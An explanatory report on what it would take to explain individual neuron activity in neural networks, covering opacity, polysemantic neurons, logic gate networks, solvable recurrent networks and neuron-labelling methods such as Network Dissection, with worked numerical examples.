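# Explainable neuron activity: what it would take to build neural networks that are not black boxes

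## Neurons, black boxes and the promise of explainable firing

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, combines them and passes on a single number. The last neurons give the network's answer, such as which digit a photograph shows or which word comes next in a sentence. A network has explainable neuron activity when people can say what makes its neurons fire and how that firing affects the answer. Most networks in use lack this, so although they often work extremely well, nobody can explain in much detail how they do it.

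Blazek and Lin (2020), two researchers at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, offered an alternative in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, which describes networks "that reason with explainable neuron activity". Whether Blazek and Lin succeeded depends on what a neuron is and what ordinary neurons lack.

### A neuron by hand

The formula for a neuron is short:

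output = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The product w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. The bias, b, is a constant, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Blazek and Lin use the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The neuron's output for a given x is its activation, or firing, and the neuron "fires" when that number is high.

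Take inputs (1, 0, 1), weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −1. The weighted sum is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5, the bias brings it down to 1.5, and f(1.5) is about 0.82. Now suppose that the inputs record whether an animal has wings, fur and a beak:

| Animal | Wings, fur, beak | w·x + b | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Bat | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

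This is a crude bird detector, and its explanation is complete: wings count strongly in favour, a beak counts a little, and fur counts against. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs, and the bat lies exactly on it. The firing depends on which side of this boundary an input lies and how far away it is.

The bird neuron is easy to read because its inputs have names. That is the part that goes missing in a larger network.

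### Layers, loss and gradient descent

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, each later layer receives the activations of the one before, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden". One ordinary network, which Blazek and Lin trained for comparison, classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. It has 394 neurons in its first layer, 60 in its second and ten outputs, one per digit. Each first-layer neuron has 784 weights, one per pixel, and the whole network has about 333,000. Each second-layer neuron has 394 inputs, none of which is labeled with a concept like "beak".

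The weights come from training, which Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* as a search for the weights whose predictions deviate least, on average, from the right answers. The loss measures this deviation, commonly as the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. If the right answer for the sparrow is 1 and the neuron gives 0.82, the loss is about 0.03.

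Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates in which direction the loss falls and how steeply, then moves the weight that way. One step of size 1 changes the bird neuron's weights to roughly (2.05, −1, 0.55) and its bias to −0.95. Its firing on the sparrow rises to 0.84 and the loss drops to 0.025. The fur weight doesn't change because the sparrow's fur input was zero. In a network with hidden layers, the program does the same calculation layer by layer, working backwards from the output. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats this process over many batches of examples.

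The loss in this procedure compares only the network's final answer with the label, so it doesn't specify what a hidden neuron should respond to. A hidden neuron's weights change in whatever direction reduces the final error, given what the other neurons are currently doing, which is also changing. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

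### Where the neurons sit in a language model

Most language models are transformers, which have more parts than the digit network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then adds its output to the list at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

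Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet", attention lets the last position draw on "keys", so the model can predict "are" rather than "is". Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers handle each position separately and contain the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, applies its nonlinear function, and adds its activation back into the stream through a second set of weights. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

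A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, and according to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (its weights and biases). Their analysis covered toy models with no MLP layers because, they said, they had had little success finding neurons that made sense individually.

Neurons are more natural units to study than the entries of the stream. One could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no particular reason for the 57th entry to mean anything. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons distinct units of the computation, though not necessarily ones that people can understand.

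Two details complicate the simple formula. An MLP neuron has a separate activation at every token, so anyone who reports one number for a whole passage has summarised; *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, takes the average. And many recent models use a different sort of neuron. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, follows the plain formula, with a smooth function called GELU in place of the sigmoid, so that activations have no ceiling at 1. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, from Meta and Google, use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums:

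a = σ(g) · u

Here σ is the fixed nonlinear function, which in these models is no longer the sigmoid itself, and g acts as a gate on u. With Llama's version of σ, g = 3 and u = −2 give an activation of about −5.7. Changing g to −3 gives about 0.3, so the gate has nearly shut the neuron off. A gated neuron can thus be strongly active in either direction, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each one as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. For such neurons, "firing" has to mean "far from zero", and a full explanation has to cover both positive and negative activations.

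### One neuron for one thing, or a pattern over many

In a local code, one neuron stands for one thing. Neuroscientists half-jokingly call the extreme case a "grandmother cell", which fires only when its owner sees their grandmother. Jerry Lettvin introduced the term around 1969 in a course at MIT, with a story about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand "mother cells" in his brain. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many cells represents the grandmother, and each of those cells also takes part in the patterns for other things.

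Distributed codes can represent more things than local codes, but their neurons are harder to interpret. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten things if each neuron stands for one thing, or 1,024 if each pattern does. Suppose two neurons represent a cat as (1, 1), a dog as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 1). The first could pass for a "pet" neuron, but the second fires for cats and cars and has no sensible label, because it is only useful in combination with the first. A neuron that fires for several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

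Recordings from human brains show the risk of labelling neurons too quickly. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and others recorded single cells in epilepsy patients who were looking at photographs. They found cells that fired for Jennifer Aniston, or for both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name. The researchers interpreted the result as sparse coding, in which a few cells respond to any one thing, and not as proof of grandmother cells, though the cells closely resembled them. The patients saw a limited set of pictures and the electrodes reached few cells, so other cells might have responded to the same actress, and other people might have set off the same cell. Naming an artificial neuron after the handful of inputs that excite it most carries the same risk.

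Language models seem to contain some of each. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the standard complaint that neurons in ordinary transformers fire in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not correspond to single neurons, a point they trace to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1986. But they found that around a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, so it would be premature to dismiss single neurons.

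### What is black about the box

A black box here means a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose route from one to the other they cannot follow. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists deliberate concealment as one source of opacity. Publishing the weights would remove that source, but it would do little to explain the digit network. Anyone who has the network can print all 333,000 weights and every activation for a particular image, then check the arithmetic line by line, and would still not know why this image was classified as a 7.

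The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity, using definitions that Hatherley and colleagues adopt. A network has training opacity when experts cannot say, on inspection, how its training data produced its weights. It has inference opacity when they cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. A network can have one without the other. If gradient descent had produced the bird neuron from thousands of animals in random order, nobody could easily say why the wing weight ended at 2 and not 1.9, but it would still be clear what the neuron does with wings.

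Training can be opaque even though people wrote the training program. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that there is nothing mysterious about the procedure, which students often program in a first course. This is compatible with what Stein and Raidl argue, because knowing the rule for each step does not make the course of the whole run clear. The run depends on the random starting weights and the data, and every update changes the network from which the next update starts. Stein and Raidl think that removing these dependencies would fundamentally change how networks learn. If they are right, some of the opacity may be permanent.

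Explainable neuron activity is meant to address inference opacity. Hatherley and colleagues attribute this kind of opacity to size, because a network has more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. If they are right, labelling neurons may not be enough, since nobody can hold a hundred thousand correct labels in mind either. The labels would help only if few neurons mattered for any one answer, or if people could group them. Size is probably not the only cause of opacity, though. The bird neuron has only three inputs, but if they had no names, nobody could recognise it as a bird detector.

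### Explaining afterwards, or building to be explained

One way to make a neural network explainable is to train it as usual and then work out what its parts do, which yields a post hoc explanation. The other is to design or train it so that the meaning of its parts is fixed or constrained from the start, which makes it interpretable by construction.

Post hoc explanation has a poor reputation among some researchers, mostly because of methods that approximate a model from the outside or highlight the image regions that most influence the output (saliency maps). The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it redundant. This seems too strong, since her argument shows that a short explanation leaves something out, not that what it keeps is false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a more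 damaging result from Julius Adebayo and others, who found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks.

In their defence of post hoc methods, Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists using an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. This is a good reason to give radiologists saliency maps, but weak evidence that the maps describe what the network computes, which an explanation of a neuron must do. Researchers can at least check a post hoc explanation of a neuron against its activations, which is an advantage over explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone.

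The second route, building networks to be explainable, looks cleaner. Gao and colleagues train transformers with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. But they call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and OpenAI presents the work as a complement to post hoc analysis of ordinary networks. Networks built this way also still need checking, because a designer's intention that a neuron should detect beaks is not evidence that it does.

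Blazek and Lin take the second route further than most. In their "essence neural networks", they give up gradient descent and compute each neuron to tell opposing concepts apart. The abstract of the journal version, *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning* (Blazek and Lin, 2021), describes the networks' processing as "intrinsically explainable" but omits the 2020 abstract's statement that they sacrifice no performance. This report judges the bolder 2020 claim that a neural network can be built in which every neuron has a purpose people can state, so that its firing is explainable by construction. According to the same claim, such a network gives up nothing in performance, compactness or training time on standard learning tasks.

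## Deciding what an explanation of a neuron must do

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that an explanation answers a why-question about a phenomenon, such as why a pendulum swings, not about an object. By that standard, "explain this neuron" is an incomplete request. It combines three questions: which inputs make the neuron fire, how its inputs and weights produce that firing, and what the firing changes downstream. Understanding the network also requires asking whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole.

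### A "dog" neuron

Suppose a network labels photographs, and the 20 photographs that most strongly activate one hidden neuron all show dogs. A researcher names it the dog neuron. In this simplified example, the neuron has a sigmoid activation, a bias of −3.5 and four inputs that are each 0 or 1: snout (weight 3), fur (1.5), lead (2) and slit pupils (−3).

| Photograph | Snout, fur, lead, slit pupils | w·x + b | Firing |
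|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lead | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Dog off the lead | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Wolf | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Fur coat beside a lead | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cat | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −5 | 0.01 |

An explanation of a neuron must describe when the neuron fires. "It fires for dogs" is correct for the strongest activations, which all come from dogs on leads. It is wrong for weaker activations, because a wolf excites the neuron exactly as much as a dog off the lead does, and a coat excites it half as much.

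The weights fully explain how the inputs make this neuron fire, as they did for the bird neuron, because the inputs have names. In a real network, "snout" would be the output of another neuron, which would also need explaining. Even with named inputs, a weight describes what an input adds given the other inputs, so the 1.5 on fur isn't a general fact about fur and dogs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

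Sometimes the weights alone are enough to show what a network computes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained a network on a randomly chosen Boolean formula (a formula over true-or-false inputs), then recovered the formula by comparing columns of the first layer's weights. This worked when the network had seen enough examples to generalise fairly well. It also helped that the researchers knew the formula paired up its inputs, because nobody has comparable knowledge of the structure of photographs.

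An explanation of a neuron should describe what its firing changes. Suppose the neuron adds twice its activation to the network's score for "dog" and the same amount to its score for "wolf". For a dog off the lead, this raises both scores by about 1.46. If the researcher sets the activation to zero, both scores fall equally and the choice between dog and wolf stays the same. The neuron helps to separate canines from everything else, and some other part of the network must tell dogs from wolves. Someone who had only the label "dog" would wrongly predict that zeroing the neuron lowers the dog score relative to the wolf score.

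Even a perfect account of this neuron leaves most of the network unexplained, and imperfect accounts may not combine well. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) describes this problem in replacing the blocks of a trained network with logic circuits. Each circuit may imitate its layer well when tested alone, but in a stack it receives the previous circuit's imperfect outputs, which are unlike the inputs used to fit it, and the errors build up. As a rough illustration, suppose each of ten layers has an explanation that is right on 95% of inputs. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the final result wrong, the chain is right on only about 60% of inputs.

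### A checklist whose items conflict

The dog neuron suggests five requirements for an explanation:

- It is true over the whole range of firing, including weak activations and, for gated neurons, negative ones.
- It is causally correct: changing the inputs it names changes the firing, and changing the firing has the effect it predicts.
- It is short enough to use.
- Its intended reader can understand it.
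- Together with the explanations of other neurons, it covers enough of the network for the purpose at hand.

It is easy to satisfy some of these and very hard to satisfy all of them.

| Explanation of the dog neuron | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | Right at the top of the range, wrong about wolves and coats | One word |
| "Furry animals with snouts, especially on leads" | Right about wolves, still wrong about coats | Seven words |
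| The four weights and the bias | Exact, if the inputs deserve their names | Five numbers |
| Every weight from the pixels upwards | Exact | Possibly millions of numbers |

A full list of weights is exact but useless as an explanation, as the digit network showed. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) accept that such a printout isn't a rationalisation, because it comes from the process that made the decision, but they consider it unusable for all but the most trivial problems. A one-word label is easy to use but inexact. The interesting descriptions fall between these two, and the best choice among them depends on how much a mistake about a fur coat would matter.

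The conflict gets worse when every neuron has to be explained. The digit network described earlier has 454 hidden neurons, so a 20-word explanation of each would come to about 9,000 words, which a reader could finish in an hour. For 100,000 neurons, the explanations would come to two million words. Some purposes require explaining only a small part of the network. Someone who only wants to know how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects might need explanations of only the hundred or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found.

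### Transparency, usefulness and truth

Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

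If people can state the purpose of every neuron in a network, the network is decomposable, but they may still be unable to simulate it. Lipton argued that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people tend to think of rules as inherently interpretable. So replacing neurons with rules achieves little if there are too many rules.

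Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, prefer to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In their most demanding kind of test, users do their real job, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers compare the model's explanations with ones that people wrote. A less demanding kind uses lay people and simpler tasks. For example, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, or decide what would have to change to produce a different output. The least demanding kind involves no people and measures a proxy, such as how few weights a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them.

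On this view, whether an explanation is short and understandable depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. "Neurological disorder" can be one chunk for a doctor, while other readers may need a list of diseases. Readers also differ in how much time they have. A doctor at a bedside has little, but a scientist may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. Some systems need no explanation, either because their errors are harmless or because long use has shown that they work. One of their examples is sorting mail by postal code. Research on explainable networks often uses a very similar task, recognising handwritten digits, even though it may not need an explanation either.

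Usefulness isn't evidence of truth, though. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. It describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking explanations, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The saliency maps that helped radiologists could in principle have worked this way.

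Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could already recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. They are right about opinions of an explanation's quality, but people can still take part. They can use the label "dog" to predict the neuron's activation on the fur coat, and a researcher can compare their predictions with the actual activation. The explanation is then judged by the network's behaviour rather than by people's opinions of it. Later sections cover numerical scores of this kind.

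They also regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any post hoc explanation, so a network built to be explainable must still be tested. They cite attention mechanisms, which some researchers considered interpretable until others cast doubt on whether the explanations were faithful. They think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", unlikely ever to be found, because an explanation shorter than the process it describes must lose something. They therefore recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. On this view, the dog label explains the top of the neuron's activation range well and the middle badly.

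Causal tests are also limited, because several incompatible explanations can pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and each circuit had several possible interpretations of what its neurons computed. When the researchers tested just two candidate algorithms, both passed, because altering a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as altering the matching neurons.

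Sheh and Monteath hold that only one explanation truly matches a system's decision process. The XOR result makes that hard to maintain for any explanation more abstract than the weights. Méloux and colleagues recognise that whether this matters depends on the goal. An engineer who wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that passes the tests. Someone who states as a fact about the network that "this neuron computes AND" should first check whether other explanations fit equally well.

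### From parts to a mechanism

Correct answers about a system's individual parts can still fail to explain how the system works. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a chip that engineers already understand completely, from the processor family used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up three games, and studied it the way neuroscientists study brains.

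First they disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because those transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that only that game needed to start. A careless researcher could have mistaken one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researchers also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly related to it.

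These are the same mistakes one could make with the dog neuron. The brightness measurements showed when the transistors were active, and the removals showed what depended on them, but neither showed what the transistors were for. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can often do this with a neural network by choosing inputs that differ in only one respect, so the result is more a reason to refine such tests than to abandon them.

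A satisfying account of the chip has several levels, and most of it doesn't involve individual transistors. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers (small memory stores) to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Philosophers of science in the "new mechanist" tradition have a similar view of explanation. To them, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts involved, what each part does and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this view to neural networks. Researchers break the system's behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). They stop at whatever level their audience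 accepts without further explanation.

Rabiza thinks single neurons are often the wrong parts to choose, because a neuron in isolation doesn't show how it contributes to overall behaviour, but his own example starts from neurons. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They labelled neurons in the first five convolutional layers, grouped them into families, and traced how simple edge detectors fed line detectors, which in turn fed curve detectors. They then set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. Rebuilding is a much better test than labelling of whether the identified parts are enough to produce the behaviour, since a missing part would show in the result. The example suggests that neurons can be good starting points if researchers then group them.

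### Does a short description exist?

Engineers designed the microprocessor in named modules, but nothing in gradient descent requires a trained network to be organized that way. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people can only meaningfully understand compact things, and they doubt that a trained network necessarily has a compact description. They count the code that defines and trains an object-recognition network as compact, since it takes under 100 lines, but not the millions of weights that training produces.

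Lillicrap and Kording's argument rests on the difference between simple and complicated tasks. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows such a short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Recognising objects is probably more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from a general principle. A network that performs as well as people must store a lot of such detail. Lillicrap and Kording add that even networks for handwritten digits can't easily be put into a form people can read. Blazek and Lin's networks would refute this claim if they work as described.

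Some evidence points the other way. IAIFI, an institute that combines AI with physics, describes a 2024 method by Eric Michaud and colleagues that automatically turned small trained recurrent networks into ordinary computer code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. This shows that gradient descent can find compact solutions and that people can extract them. But each of these tasks has a short algorithm, so they are more like tic-tac-toe than Go.

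A more general reply, from *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), is that only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, and that it should be possible to describe what those sets have in common. Thompson adds that what counts as intelligible changes as researchers acquire new concepts and tools, and that the true explanation might be complicated. These are reasons to keep looking for a short description, but they don't show that one exists.

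Lillicrap and Kording's doubt applies mainly to whole networks. They could be right even if the dog neuron, or every neuron taken separately, had a short, accurate explanation. The difficulty would be reading all those explanations and combining them.

### Logic gates: every part known

This has already happened in some networks. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues replaced each neuron with a logic gate that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 16 such gates, including AND, OR and XOR. The connections are set at random and never change, so training only chooses the gate at each position.

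Gradient descent can't choose between gates directly, because it works only on quantities that change smoothly. So during training, Petersen and colleagues let inputs take any value from 0 to 1 and treat them as probabilities. AND becomes a·b, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.18 and XOR gives 0.74. Each neuron holds a probability for each of the 16 gates and outputs the weighted average of their results. For the same inputs, a neuron that is 70% AND, 30% XOR outputs about 0.35. Gradient descent adjusts these probabilities. After training, each neuron keeps only its most probable gate, which changes accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1 percentage points.

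The final network has no weights. To classify an image, it counts how many gates in each class's group of outputs give a 1, then picks the class with the highest count. A network of 48,000 gates reached 97.7% accuracy on MNIST, and one of 384,000 reached 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the largest network had 5.12 million gates and reached 62%. The purpose was speed, and the smaller MNIST network can classify over a million images per second on a single processor core.

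Each gate is easier to explain than any ordinary neuron because a table with four rows describes its behaviour completely. But that table describes the gate in terms of two other gates. A gate in the fourth layer can depend on 16 of the network's inputs, so a table of when it fires in terms of the image could need 65,536 rows. A gate in the eighth layer can depend on 256 inputs, which would take more than 10⁷⁷ rows. The dog neuron had inputs called "snout" and "fur", but nobody has a name for what these gates' inputs represent. The four-row table is therefore exact but gives almost no idea of which photographs make the gate fire.

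Petersen and colleagues found some overall structure in the gates of a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. AND, OR and their negations were more common in the first layer, many gates in the middle layers only passed on or inverted one input, and XOR and its negation dominated the last layer. These patterns describe the gates as a group, but they don't explain why the network labels a photograph as a dog.

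Smaller networks help only up to a point. *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) trains the connections as well as the gates, and reaches 98.45% on MNIST with 8,000 gates. That is a huge reduction, but still more than twice the number of transistors in the old microprocessor, and no designer can tell us what the modules are. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have also extended the approach to convolutional and recurrent networks.

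Logic can produce readable networks when the task is small and the inputs have names. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains networks of AND, OR and NOT operations that yield IF-THEN rules for tables of medical and industrial data. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) trains small networks whose components people can read as formulas of AND, XOR and OR. In both cases, readability depends as much on the inputs and the size of the task as on the gates.

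Knowing every gate also makes it possible to prove things about a network without understanding how it works. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated small networks, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates, into logical formulas. They used a solver to search for two people who differed only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and received different confident predictions. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair in this sense for every possible input. The checks for gender and ethnicity succeeded within eight hours, except for networks with more than 100 gates per layer on one credit dataset. However, the guarantee often holds only above a certain level of confidence. For a regulator with one specific concern, such a proof could be more useful than thousands of neuron labels.

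### Solvable equations: no part named

Researchers can also explain a whole network well without assigning a concept to each unit. Lyle Muller's group at Western University in Canada builds recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over many steps, and solves the equations that govern this activity.

A simple linear network shows what solving means. Let z(t) be the list of all units' states at step t, and let each step multiply it by a fixed matrix of weights, B:

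z(t+1) = B·z(t), so z(t) = Bᵗ·z(0)

For most matrices, one can then write the state at any step as a sum of fixed patterns:

z(t) = c₁λ₁ᵗv₁ + c₂λ₂ᵗv₂ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity across the units, c is how much of that pattern the starting state contains, and λ is the number that multiplies the pattern at every step. The formula gives the state after 100 steps without running the first 99, and it shows which patterns will grow, fade or oscillate. The natural parts of this explanation are patterns over many units.

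*Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network* (Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) uses such a solution to explain how a network divides an image into objects. Each unit's state is a complex number, which has a size (amplitude) and an angle (phase), so these units don't quite fit the usual definition of a neuron as something that passes on a single number. Amplitude can encode a pixel's brightness, and units that belong to the same object can have similar phases. Waves of activity travel across the network, and the exact solution describes how they separate the objects. The network uses the same weights for every image.

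If the network separates a dog from the grass behind it, no single unit stands for the dog. A unit's phase is informative only when compared with the phases of other units, so it would be a mistake to ask what one unit stands for. But the researchers can still explain how each unit's activity arises and how the activity of all the units produces the result. No one can explain both for a large logic gate network.

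The range of tasks is narrow so far. The group started with squares and triangles, then found that the network could also segment a handful of natural photographs, including one of a polar bear in snow. A related network performs basic logic operations, passes secure messages and stores memories. Separating a bear from the snow around it is much easier than recognising a bear, which requires detailed knowledge that Lillicrap and Kording expect to be hard to compress. Muller attributes the success to "simplifying the process to gain mathematical insight", but nobody can solve the equations of most networks in use this way.

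## Writing an explanation for a neuron in a trained network

Researchers usually start explaining a trained network by working out what makes each neuron fire. Most methods for this reveal little about how the weights produce the firing or what effect it has. They are worth trying roughly in the order below, since the later ones build on the results of the first.

### Finding or making the strongest inputs

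The simplest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the 10 or 20 that activate it most. In a language model, researchers rank passages by the neuron's highest activation on any token and highlight the tokens that caused it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B with about a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. This model has gated neurons, so they kept separate lists for the most positive and most negative activations. One neuron's positive list included "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast", while its negative list, which a search for only the most positive activations would have missed, was full of places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound.

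Some neurons don't have a clear preference. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check for one by dividing the activation that a neuron exceeds on only 1% of inputs by its median activation, and they skip neurons whose ratio is below 10. This is a sensible precaution because a neuron whose strongest activations are hardly stronger than its usual ones still has 20 inputs that activate it most, and someone who looks hard enough will find a pattern in them.

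When a label fails, it is usually because, like the dog neuron's, it fits only the top of the activation range. The method is also slow. An expert on Choi and colleagues' team needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron to write and refine descriptions. At that rate, the model's 458,752 neurons would take 27,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

Researchers can also synthesise an input instead of searching for one, a method called feature visualisation or activation maximisation. The program starts with an image of random noise. At each step, it calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation and changes the pixels to increase it. This works like training by gradient descent, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The result is an often strange picture of what the neuron responds to most. It can show things that no photograph in the collection shows separately,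 such as a fur texture without an animal. The procedure doesn't transfer easily to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

For the dog neuron, synthesis would increase the snout, fur and lead and remove the slit pupils. The result would be a dog on a lead, which again gives no hint about wolves. Ji and colleagues note that people typically have to inspect such pictures to decide whether they make sense. The pictures can also mislead, as Robert Geirhos and others have shown that feature visualisations are easy to manipulate. It seems best to treat them as a source of guesses.

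### Matching the firing to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the step from examples to a label. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The method applies to convolutional networks, which use the same neuron at every position in an image, so that each neuron produces a grid of activations. It has four steps:

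1. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that threshold as "on" and the rest as "off".
3. Compare this mask with the mask for each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either, totalled over the dataset.
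4. Keep the concept with the highest score, provided that it is above 0.04.

Suppose the neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the "dog" mask covers 3,000, and they share 400. The IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11, which is above the threshold of 0.04, so "dog" qualifies. The threshold is less lax than it sounds because the neuron's mask is small by design. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% can't score above 0.1 even when it lies entirely inside the concept.

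To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether each label described the image patches that most activated its neuron. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Among neurons that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because the dataset had too few words for simple colours and textures.

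The method's main weakness is that it can only give a neuron a label that is in the dataset, so the label may be roughly right, or the neuron may get none. For one AlexNet neuron, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

Network Dissection provided evidence that single neurons are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old neurons. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

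### Combining concepts into formulas

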